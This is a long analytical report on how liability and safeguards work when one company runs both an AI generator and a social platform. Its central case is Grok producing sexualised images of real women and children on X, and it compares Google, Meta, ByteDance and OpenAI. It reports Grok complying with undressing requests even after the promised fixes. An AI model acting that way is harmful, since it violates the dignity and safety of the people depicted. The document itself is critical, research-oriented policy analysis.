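# Allocating responsibility when the AI model developer and the distribution platform are one company

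## What changes when one company owns both the model and the platform

When someone makes a harmful image with AI and posts it online, two kinds of company are usually involved. A model developer trains the generative model, the software that turns a written request into a picture, video or text, and decides which requests the model will reject. A distribution platform runs the service where people post and view the result. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for two separate businesses, but several large companies now do both, and for them the rules can overlap or leave a gap.

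This became a practical problem with Grok, a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Grok answers users in public on X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also controls. In late 2025 and early 2026, it produced so many sexualised images of women and children on X that regulators around the world began asking who was responsible for them, and under which law.

### Two layers and their safeguards

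The generation layer is the model and the tool through which a user types a request or uploads a photograph and gets a picture back. The distribution layer is what the platform then does with that picture: posting, recommendation, search and removal. A safeguard is any measure at either layer that prevents or limits misuse.

Safeguards at the generation layer act before a picture reaches an audience. *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024), an article from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sorts the options by who can apply them. Developers can remove harmful material from a model's training data, attack their own model to find its weak points (red teaming), and filter its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 generator uses several of these checks in sequence. The system can refuse a request at the outset. If the request gets through, a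 separate monitoring model checks all the text and images going into the generator and blocks the job if anything breaks OpenAI's policies. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it, which matters because an innocent-sounding request can still yield a sexual picture. Developers can also limit access by restricting a feature to certain users or by blocking people who keep trying to break the rules.

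A platform's safeguards act on content that a user has posted or is trying to upload. Platforms can look for abusive material with automated classifiers, human reviewers and hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known abusive images. Ofcom recommended hash matching to platforms in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*. The technique works well against re-uploads but badly against newly generated images, which have no fingerprint on file. A platform can also label AI-made content, or remove a post and suspend the account. Or it can leave a post up but keep it out of recommendations, an approach that X was calling "freedom of speech, not reach" by early 2024, as Cohen (2024) reported in *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread*.

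None of these measures is reliable alone. Ofcom's discussion paper *Deepfake Defences* (2024) warned that prompt filters can block legitimate work such as political satire, and that people who mean harm can remove some watermarks and other marks of origin. Labels do little for the victim of a fake nude, who is humiliated even if viewers know the picture is fake. Ofcom said every company along the supply chain should act. But the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies mainly to "downstream" platforms that deal with users, so Ofcom could only urge "upstream" developers to take equivalent steps.

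### The older arrangement: the Taylor Swift images

The spread of deepfakes of Taylor Swift shows how the layers worked when they belonged to different companies. In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-made pictures of her spread across X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, citing The Verge, reports that one post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts and stayed up for about 17 hours before X removed it. In some regions, X's trending list promoted the phrase "Taylor Swift AI", which sent more people to the pictures.

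Reporters at 404 Media, a technology news site, traced the pictures to the message board 4chan and to a group on the messaging app Telegram, where people were using Microsoft Designer, a free text-to-image tool, to make sexual images of celebrities. VentureBeat noted that Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. So OpenAI trained the model, Microsoft offered the tool, and X supplied the mass audience.

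Each company then changed the part it controlled. According to Platformer, Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within hours of the story gaining traction. Microsoft also added further protections to Designer and warned that people who repeatedly tried to break its rules could lose access, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. X suspended the account behind the most prominent post and, over the following weekend, blocked searches for Swift's name. However, people could still find posts that mentioned her name by putting it in quotation marks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images* (2024).

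Microsoft could not remove posts from X, and X had no control over what Designer generated. The evidence was also split, with Microsoft holding the prompts and X holding the posts. According to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, Microsoft said its investigation had been unable to confirm that the images on X came from Designer. Journalists linked the images to the tool. The system did not work, given the 17-hour delay, but either company could act against the images without damaging its own product, because X had no commercial reason to protect Designer and Microsoft gained nothing from the traffic on X.

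### What integration changes

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study of public conversations with Grok, break the older process into four steps. An abuser had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload pictures of the target, generate the fake in private, and then post it somewhere public. Each step cost some effort, and the gap between making the picture and publishing it gave someone a chance to intervene. On X the steps collapse into one. The tool sits inside the platform, the victim's photograph is often already there, and Grok delivers the picture as a public reply in the thread. A user who asks for the image has, by asking, published it. (Grok also runs in its own app and on its own website, where the user still has to carry the picture to an audience.)

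A company that owns both the model and the platform can see the whole exchange around a generated picture. Fontana and colleagues found that they often could not judge an exchange from Grok's reply alone, because the harm lay in the relation between the earlier post, the user's request and the resulting picture. X has all three whenever Grok answers in a thread, whereas no single company did in the Swift case. X also knows which pictures its own model made. Even outside researchers could separate Grok's images from users' uploads, using the data that X's website returns with each post. An integrated company would struggle to claim, as Microsoft did in 2024, that it was unsure where a picture came from, at least for pictures that never left its own service.

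A company that owns both the model and the platform can also choose where to apply safeguards. It can restrict what the model generates and moderate the feed lightly, or do the reverse. Separate companies have less choice, because the developer has to assume that some platform will carry whatever its model makes, and the platform has to assume that users can find a model to make nearly anything. OpenAI openly described such a choice for Sora, its now-closed video app with a social feed. It set firm limits on creation where the risks were highest and relied on reports and takedowns for the rest, so that users had room to experiment. This can be a sensible way to allocate safety resources, but it also means that a company that makes its generator permissive does so knowing how its own platform will handle the output.

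Common ownership also changes the finances. The clearest account is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Musk's rocket company, by then the owner of both xAI and X, filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. SpaceX called X "a foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. It reported Grok, X and its AI computing capacity as a single segment, with revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of about twice that. Its count of "daily posts" includes both activity on X and users' interactions with Grok. SpaceX reported that the two services together reached roughly 550 million people a month in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. When a user asks Grok for a picture and others view it on X, SpaceX benefits from the use of both the model and the platform, and X also supplies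 new material for the model.

Owning both layers could weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to prevent harmful images. A company that earns from both may also lose money at both, through moderation costs, lost advertisers and fines, which gives it a reason to stop a harmful image before it is generated. But common ownership does remove the check that two independent companies had on each other. A platform that disliked a rival's image tool could ban its output, and a developer could cut off a customer who misused its model. Inside one group, colleagues with the same boss make both decisions. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the shareholder votes after the share sale. An independent refusal then has to come from outside the group, for instance from an app store or a government.

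### Legal forms, and the history of xAI and X

"One company" can describe several legal structures. A single legal entity may train the model and run the platform, in which case one defendant answers for both. A parent company may do one of these jobs and own a subsidiary that does the other. Or the developer and the platform may be sister companies, which share an owner but don't own each other. These structures can look identical to a user, but they differ in court because the law ordinarily treats each company as a separate person with its own duties and debts.

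xAI and X have been through more than one of these arrangements in under two years. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and founded xAI the following March. The two were sister companies when Grok reached X's paying subscribers, so the products came together well before the businesses did. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion. "xAI and X's futures are intertwined," Musk said at the time, in a remark that Fortune (2026) recalled. The deal put both under one holding company, which Bloomberg, in *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), described as the owner of the AI start-up and the social network alike.

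SpaceX acquired that holding company on 2 February 2026, during the outcry over Grok's images. In May, Musk announced that xAI would no longer be a separate company and that Grok and X would form SpaceX's AI division. The business became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Documents from 2026 can therefore refer to the same developer by three different names.

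The developer and the platform remained separate legal entities after the announcement in May. By late October the developer's terms of service named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company, and X Corp. remained a subsidiary of that company. A "division" or a "segment" describes how a group manages and reports its business, and nobody can sue one. The difference matters to investors as well as victims. SpaceX had warned that it might lose access to some markets because of inquiries into the images, and The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out SpaceX as a whole or only xAI.

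### Once, twice, or differently at each layer

Suppose a user in a public thread asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, and Grok does it. Should the company answer for that once, twice, or differently as model developer and as platform owner?

The argument for holding the company responsible only once is that there was one request, one picture and one injured person. If two regulators punish the same event, the company may pay double or receive conflicting instructions. On this view, the law should place the duty on the layer where prevention is cheapest, which will often be generation.

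A company that owns both the model and the platform could be held to the duties of both roles, which would treat it the same as two separate companies. If Microsoft had made the picture and X had carried it, each would have had the duties of its own role, and it is hard to see why a merger should remove one set. But some existing rules depend on there being a second company. Host immunity, for example, shields a platform from liability for what other people post. When the platform's own chatbot posts the picture, it is much less clear who supplied it.

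If the company's duties differed by layer, they would depend on what it knew and could do at each stage. When the model receives a request for a picture, the company can decline it. Once the picture is posted, the company can see the post, its audience and the victim's complaint, and can remove the picture or stop recommending it. Such a rule could also count what the company knows at one layer as known at the other, so a company whose model made the picture could not claim, as a host, to be unaware of it. The drawback is that lawyers would have to separate generation from distribution in a product whose designers worked to combine them.

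An integrated company sometimes acts only as the developer or only as the platform. If a user saves a picture from Grok's app and sends it to a Telegram group, the company that owns Grok and X has acted only as a developer. If someone posts a picture from Microsoft Designer on X, the company has acted only as a platform. It acts as both when Grok replies in public on X. A law written only for that last case could easily miss the other two.

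## Grok on X: what happened and what was measured

The first cases of Grok undressing people in photographs at users' request surfaced on X in May 2025, more than half a year before the practice became an international scandal. Grok altered pictures of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites an anonymous person who had worked on Grok's image generator. This person had often seen such requests since the spring and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. The account is one person's recollection, but outsiders had also noticed the practice by June, when an X post about it drew more than 27 million views. In August xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content, including full nudity, to Grok's own website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief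 from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms.

### The surge of late December

In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an X account could alter a picture. A user could tag Grok's public account under a post and receive the edited picture as a public reply, or use an "Edit image" button that did not go through Grok's account. Grok's separate app and website also offered image generation.

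On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and demand for such images rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, thought the trend had started with adult performers who had Grok sexualise their own pictures as marketing, according to Gold, in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. Other users soon made the same requests about women who had never consented.

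By then the four steps that Fontana and colleagues described (finding a tool, getting a photograph, making the fake and posting it) had become a single public reply. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) uses AI Forensics data on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those came from someone who had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. The replies include harmless questions, so the 97.5% figure does not measure abuse. But people mostly used Grok under other people's posts, where a photograph was often already in place and the person in it could see the result.

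One of those people was a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend. She told Bloomberg that two strangers used Grok to remove the boyfriend and then undress her in stages (*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, Bloomberg in The Star, 2026). She and her friends reported the images to X and never received a response.

The company at first treated the problem as misconduct by users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account added that X removed such material and suspended the accounts responsible. Those measures apply at the distribution layer, after the picture is public. For several more days, any user could have Grok post a picture of someone else undressed.

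### How many images Grok made

Several groups tried to measure the surge. The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate. Musk had sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the lawsuit, and an appeal was pending when the CCDH published its figures. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracks deepfakes, produced the hourly count that Bloomberg reported. The estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, so their headline numbers cannot be compared directly.

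| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
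| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January, out of about 4.4 million | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images posted by Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The CCDH and the Times broadly agree on how many images Grok posted. The CCDH counted about 200,000 more, which is consistent with the two additional days it covered. They disagree about how many were sexualised. The Times counted only images of women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the CCDH included everyone and treated ordinary swimwear as revealing. The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH also used an AI tool to sort images, though a spokesperson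 told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*).

The CCDH's estimate for children rests on far fewer cases. The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000, of which 101 appeared to show children, according to results reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up those 101 gives 23,338 across the whole period. With so few cases, chance alone could move that estimate by about a fifth in either direction, to roughly 19,000 or 28,000. Judging the age of a person in an AI-made picture adds an error that nobody has quantified.

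Bouchaud's 2% figure for people who appeared to be 18 or younger includes children who were fully dressed. Bouchaud inspected those pictures by hand and found that 30 of them, or 0.15% of the sample, showed girls or young women in minimal attire. The CCDH's share was about 0.5%. However, most of the period Bouchaud studied fell before the surge, and Bouchaud did not claim the collection was exhaustive.

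Oh's count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour gives the best sense of how Grok compared with specialist sites, since five other leading sources of such images averaged 79 an hour. It is less useful as a measure of Grok's total output. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which would imply about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, while the Times's total works out at about 20,000. Oh may have seen only part of the output or caught a quieter day, and Bloomberg did not explain how Oh gathered the images. Multiplying 6,700 by the length of the surge would therefore produce an unreliable total.

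None of these four figures is a count of non-consensual intimate imagery. The CCDH did not look at users' requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out, so it counted an invented woman in a swimsuit the same as a real woman whose photograph a stranger had altered. Later accounts often missed this distinction. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which sets out findings under Canadian privacy law, summarised the news coverage as reporting "millions of sexually explicit deepfakes of real and identifiable individuals". Neither the Times nor the CCDH established that millions of images were explicit, or that millions showed identifiable people. Copyleaks did try to identify non-consensual cases. According to Indicator, its deliberately conservative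 estimate was much lower, at roughly one a minute among the images it could observe on 31 December, the first day of the surge. The number of victims in those weeks is unknown, although even the lowest estimates imply a great many.

### What the January limits achieved

On 9 January (8 January in the Times's account), X restricted image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. This safeguard at the generation layer limited who could request images without changing what the model would make. Everyone could still use the "Edit image" button, the app and the website. Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images on X fell considerably. AI Forensics found that verified users had accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It complained that X had monetised the capability instead of removing it.

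By 14 January, regulators in several countries were investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. X went further that day, announcing that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. This time the company changed what the generator was supposed to refuse. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. X also promised to block people from making such images where they were illegal, and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app after the announcement.

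The best evidence of an effect on X is that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics took this as a sign of new safeguards. The timing doesn't fit X's account well, because the measurement was largely complete before the ban on edits could have had much effect. X may have tightened its filters before announcing it. The earlier paywall may also have changed who was making requests, and therefore the kinds of images Grok produced.

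Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with dozens of controlled prompts after the new limits, and it still produced sexualised images. Grok complied less often in a second round, but Reuters could not tell whether this was due to a change in the model, a change in policy or chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. A test like this can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often ordinary users get past it.

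X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29 were still on X on 15 January. Engadget reported that even after a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open it. Because one company owned both the generator and the platform, it could in principle have searched its own records for these images without waiting for a complaint.

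### The Delft study: what remained on X

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied what Grok was still doing on X a month later. They asked X for research data in late 2025, but X declined, so they collected their own. They set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times each day and recorded the latest conversations, usually about 20 at a time. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, this produced 2,039,067 conversations, which approximate a random sample of Grok's recent public activity.

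Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. They used Qwen3.5, an open-source AI model that can analyse text and images together, to flag conversations in which the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

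In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user wrote as if they were the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Leaving those out gives 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% comes from excluding or including these 57 cases and is not a margin of error. The real uncertainty is much larger. The researchers could not verify consent in any individual case and relied on how users phrased their requests.

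To check the classifier, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which Qwen3.5 had flagged. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73 for the request and 0.74 for Grok's compliance (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Measured against their majority verdict, Qwen3.5 found about 98% of the true cases but raised many false alarms. The manual review removed the false alarms, rejecting 42% of the flagged conversations.

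The researchers concluded that the model had probably missed few cases, which seems a little optimistic. In a sample this small, a 98% detection rate means one missed case per question. But only half of the test sample was unflagged, compared with about 95% of the full set. If the model missed one case in every hundred unflagged conversations, there would be roughly 470 more cases and the overall rate would be about 4%. X or the users may also have deleted some of the worst images before the team could retrieve them. The single reviewer who made the final decisions may have been too strict or too lenient. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "a few per cent".

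In about 86% of the confirmed conversations, the abuse had one target, and 81% of the people targeted were "feminine-presenting", the researchers' term for how someone appears in the picture. Two researchers checked the model's labels and found them 96% accurate for the number of targets and 99.5% accurate for gender presentation, but only 52% accurate for a person's public role. The finding that private individuals made up 23% of targets, close behind content creators and celebrities, is therefore rough, though the targets clearly included people outside public life.

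Most requests were to alter an existing photograph, often by changing the person's clothes, and three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that looks for explicit words or nudity will miss many of these requests, because each edit can seem innocent without the photograph and the earlier messages. Fontana and colleagues recommended checking the whole conversation before Grok publishes its reply.

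The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, about 4% of those who had asked Grok for images. The 170 people who made repeat requests accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Suspending persistent offenders would have noticeably reduced the number of cases, though hundreds of other people made only one such request. X had already restricted these requests to subscribers, so the repeat offenders were presumably paying customers whom the company could identify.

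The 3% and the CCDH's 65% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the January measures worked. The CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear, while the Delft team counted only cases where a user explicitly requested intimate imagery of a real person and the resulting picture fulfilled the request. The Delft study also took place entirely after the restrictions and had no comparable sample from the January peak. The daily rate mostly stayed in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%, so the abuse was continuing rather than tailing off after a single burst. Because the team looked only at public conversations, it could not measure private use of Grok or how far the pictures spread through resharing.

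### The routes outside X

Some of the most serious material came from outside Grok's public replies, so counts of its posts on X would not include it. In January the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) that users of a dark web forum were boasting of having made sexualised images of girls with Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. The foundation's analysts found criminal imagery of children aged between 11 and 13 that appeared to come from the tool.

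AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It did not explain how it selected the conversations, so the proportion is weak evidence of typical use of the app and website. The finding does show that Grok could make far more explicit pictures there than its account was posting on X. As of 20 January, Grok could still generate sexualised images of individuals.

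By 19 March xAI had limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on the app and website too. Free users could no longer generate images with it, but subscribers could still make the same pictures, as they could after the first restriction on X. Outside researchers have no sample of private requests from before and after the change, so its effect is unknown.

In June WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised videos of famous women, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the prompts that WIRED tried, while Gemini rejected one and accepted another. Because Grok hosted the videos, it was also a small distribution platform itself, and restricting its replies on X would not have removed the videos.

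### The people responsible for safety

Former employees said very few people worked on these problems. For most of 2025 xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. That team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so the figure does not include everyone who dealt with abusive images. A small group of senior staff held much of the remaining responsibility. Three of them announced in early December, shortly before the surge, that they were leaving. Gold identified them as the head of product safety and the leaders of two teams that worked on the model's safety and behaviour after its initial training.

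X's safety staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. X's main defence against child abuse material was hash matching, which would not automatically catch a newly edited picture. X's staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact, and Gold's sources said the staff had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. Although one holding company owned both businesses by this time, the people who moderated the platform still had no effective way to change the generator.

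Most of this evidence comes from anonymous current or former staff, and neither company answered the reporters' detailed questions. One former engineer, Devin Kim, has made similar allegations under his own name. He claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). One of Gold's sources described a meeting, shortly before the surge, at which Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. After the scandal, xAI began recruiting more safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abusive content.

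## How Google, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI handle both layers

X's moderators had little influence over Grok even after one holding company owned both businesses. That could be a weakness of integrated companies in general, or it could come from choices made at xAI and X. Looking at other companies that own both layers can help show which. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues studied the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 (*Governance of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Seventeen offered built-in AI tools, and 14 of those described some control over what the tools could make or how users could share it. Published policies are weak evidence of actual practice, but the count shows that owning both layers is common. If ownership alone led to results like Grok's, similar scandals should have turned up at other companies.

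The few direct comparisons suggest that the company's own choices mattered more than whether it owned both the model and the platform. Google and Meta both own enormous platforms, yet their models refused most of the prompts that Reuters and WIRED tried. These tests were small, and no dataset for YouTube, Instagram or TikTok is comparable to the two million conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected on X. The lack of a comparable scandal at those companies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

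Unlike Grok's public replies on X, the tools from Google, Meta and ByteDance mostly let users make something before deciding whether to post it, which leaves time for a check before it goes public.

That check depends on whether the platform can recognise what the generator made. If a user makes a clip inside the platform's own app, the company can record its origin. If the user saves the clip and uploads it later, the platform usually needs a mark in the file. That mark can be metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture. The best-known metadata standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Metadata is easy to lose when someone edits or re-saves a file. An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the image, but only someone with the right detector can read it.

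### Google: Veo and YouTube

Google's video model, Veo, generates clips for YouTube, and so does Dream Screen, a YouTube tool for making backgrounds and short scenes. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI labels on four platforms, found that an image and a video from Gemini both carried Content Credentials and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

Since May 2026 YouTube has automatically labelled videos that make significant use of AI, even when the creator has not disclosed it. Creators can dispute a label unless the video came from Veo or Dream Screen, or its metadata confirms that AI generated all of it, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Google can be stricter with clips from its own tools because it has good evidence of where they came from. YouTube does not recommend labelled videos less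 often or stop them earning money, The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reported.

YouTube also offers likeness detection, which searches the site for deepfakes of people who have uploaded photographs of themselves. It should work whichever company's model made the video, which is an advantage over a system that recognises only Google's output. But it starts only after a video is published, and the person shown has to enrol, review the matches and request removal. EMARKETER described it only as a way to find videos already on YouTube, and there is no public sign that enrolling also stops Veo from generating that person's face.

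Google was slow to use what it knew about its own AI output to label content. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. By March 2026 Google was adding Content Credentials more consistently, but YouTube still labelled only about half of the AI content in Indicator's second audit. Rijsbosch and colleagues later found a sharp rise in labels on videos uploaded from July 2026 onwards. They thought YouTube's new detection system might explain the rise, though people may also have been uploading more AI videos.

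### Meta: Meta AI, Instagram and Vibes

Meta builds its generator into Facebook and Instagram, where users can expand photographs or get help writing posts, and advertisers can make AI-generated adverts. In September 2025 it added Vibes, a feed inside its Meta AI service that contains only AI-generated clips, which users can make or remix with text prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*. Labels add little in a feed where everything is artificial, so the important questions are which requests the generator refuses and what happens when someone takes a clip elsewhere. There is little public evidence on either, beyond the few prompts that Reuters and WIRED tried on Meta's models.

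There is much more evidence about labels. Meta began applying them to a wider range of AI images, video and audio in May 2024, after a recommendation from its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* says the "AI info" label is applied when the file contains an industry-standard marker or the user discloses the use of AI.

The first trigger worked badly. In March 2026 Instagram labelled only 15 of the 105 synthetic images that Indicator posted, the worst result of the five platforms it tested. Meta sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind Content Credentials, yet Meta AI did not seem to be adding them to its images. It instead used a simpler metadata tag, according to IPTC, the news industry standards body that maintains the tag. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not detect that tag. Instagram apparently checked for it but recognised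 only some of Meta AI's images. The cause is unclear, though Indicator found that results depended partly on which device it used to upload a file.

Instagram had improved a great deal by September, when it labelled 14 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. The labelled files included images from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had evidently become better at recognising other companies' output. Viewers may still miss the labels, because only 60% of the AI labels in the researchers' wider collection of Instagram posts were visible on the post itself. The rest were in the description, one or two clicks away.

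Meta moderates synthetic media as well as labeling it. About 9% of the moderation decisions that Instagram reported to the EU's public database between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned content it had tagged as synthetic media. In nearly all of those cases, Instagram removed the content or showed it to fewer people. The figures do not measure how much of that content was made with Meta's own tools.

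### ByteDance: Seedance, CapCut and TikTok

ByteDance released its video model, Seedance 2.0, in China in February 2026. A clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt circulated, and Disney, Netflix and other studios sent legal demands within days. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. According to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026), the association based its complaint on videos that people had posted on social media and publicly attributed to Seedance.

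ByteDance said it was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users". Musk had taken a similar position in January, when he blamed Grok's images on the people who requested them. The association rejected this view, arguing in a passage of the letter carried by ArcaMax that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' work without consent and released it without guardrails. The studios had found the clips on social platforms, but they wanted ByteDance to change the generator.

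ByteDance then released the model in stages through CapCut, its video-editing app. Paying users in seven countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, got it first, and the United States followed on 7 April. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists the restrictions. During the initial rollout, users could not make videos from images or footage containing real faces. CapCut also blocked prompts and source material that broke its policies, checked the result before showing it to the user, and added visible and invisible watermarks as well as Content Credentials.

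The rule on faces applies whether or not the person in a photograph agreed, so the company does not have to judge consent. A similar rule on X would have prevented much of the abuse in the Delft study, since most of those requests altered an existing photograph. CapCut's rule would also stop someone from animating a picture of their own family, which may be why CapCut presented it as a restriction for the initial rollout. These descriptions come from CapCut, and there is no independent test of how well the restrictions work. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that it was unclear whether the safeguards also covered people who used Seedance through other companies' software. A developer can have strict rules in its own app while the same model is available elsewhere without them.

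On the platform side, TikTok (2025) announced an invisible watermark that only it could read. It planned to add the mark to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrived with Content Credentials, so that it could still recognise them after the metadata was gone. Keeping the mark private makes it harder to remove, but Instagram and YouTube cannot use it. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos by November 2025, and C2PA later put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content. It is impossible to tell from these totals how much AI content TikTok missed without knowing how much it carries.

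TikTok is also less integrated in the United States than elsewhere. A joint venture with majority American ownership now runs the service there under its own content moderation safeguards, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. In August 2026 the Motion Picture Association and ByteDance signed a memorandum on guardrails for AI video and image models that covers both layers. It applies to TikTok, the American joint venture, CapCut and ByteDance's AI generation service, Dreamina, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). The two sides did not readily share specifics, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, so outsiders cannot check whether ByteDance complies. The memorandum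 is about intellectual property, and private individuals whose faces appear in fakes have no trade association to negotiate for them.

### OpenAI: the Sora app

OpenAI combined both layers most completely in Sora, a single app where users generated short videos, shared them and followed each other. The app went viral in autumn 2025 and soon caused alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

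Sora's most interesting safeguard was a consent setting. Users could create a "Cameo", a reusable version of their own likeness, and make it public to let others put them in videos, as Appleosophy's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on its Sora AI Video Creation Tool* described. Because people had accounts on the platform, OpenAI could ask for their permission before anyone generated a video of them. A stand-alone image tool has no easy way to reach the person in a photograph. There is little evidence of how well this worked, especially for people who had never joined Sora but whose pictures were available online.

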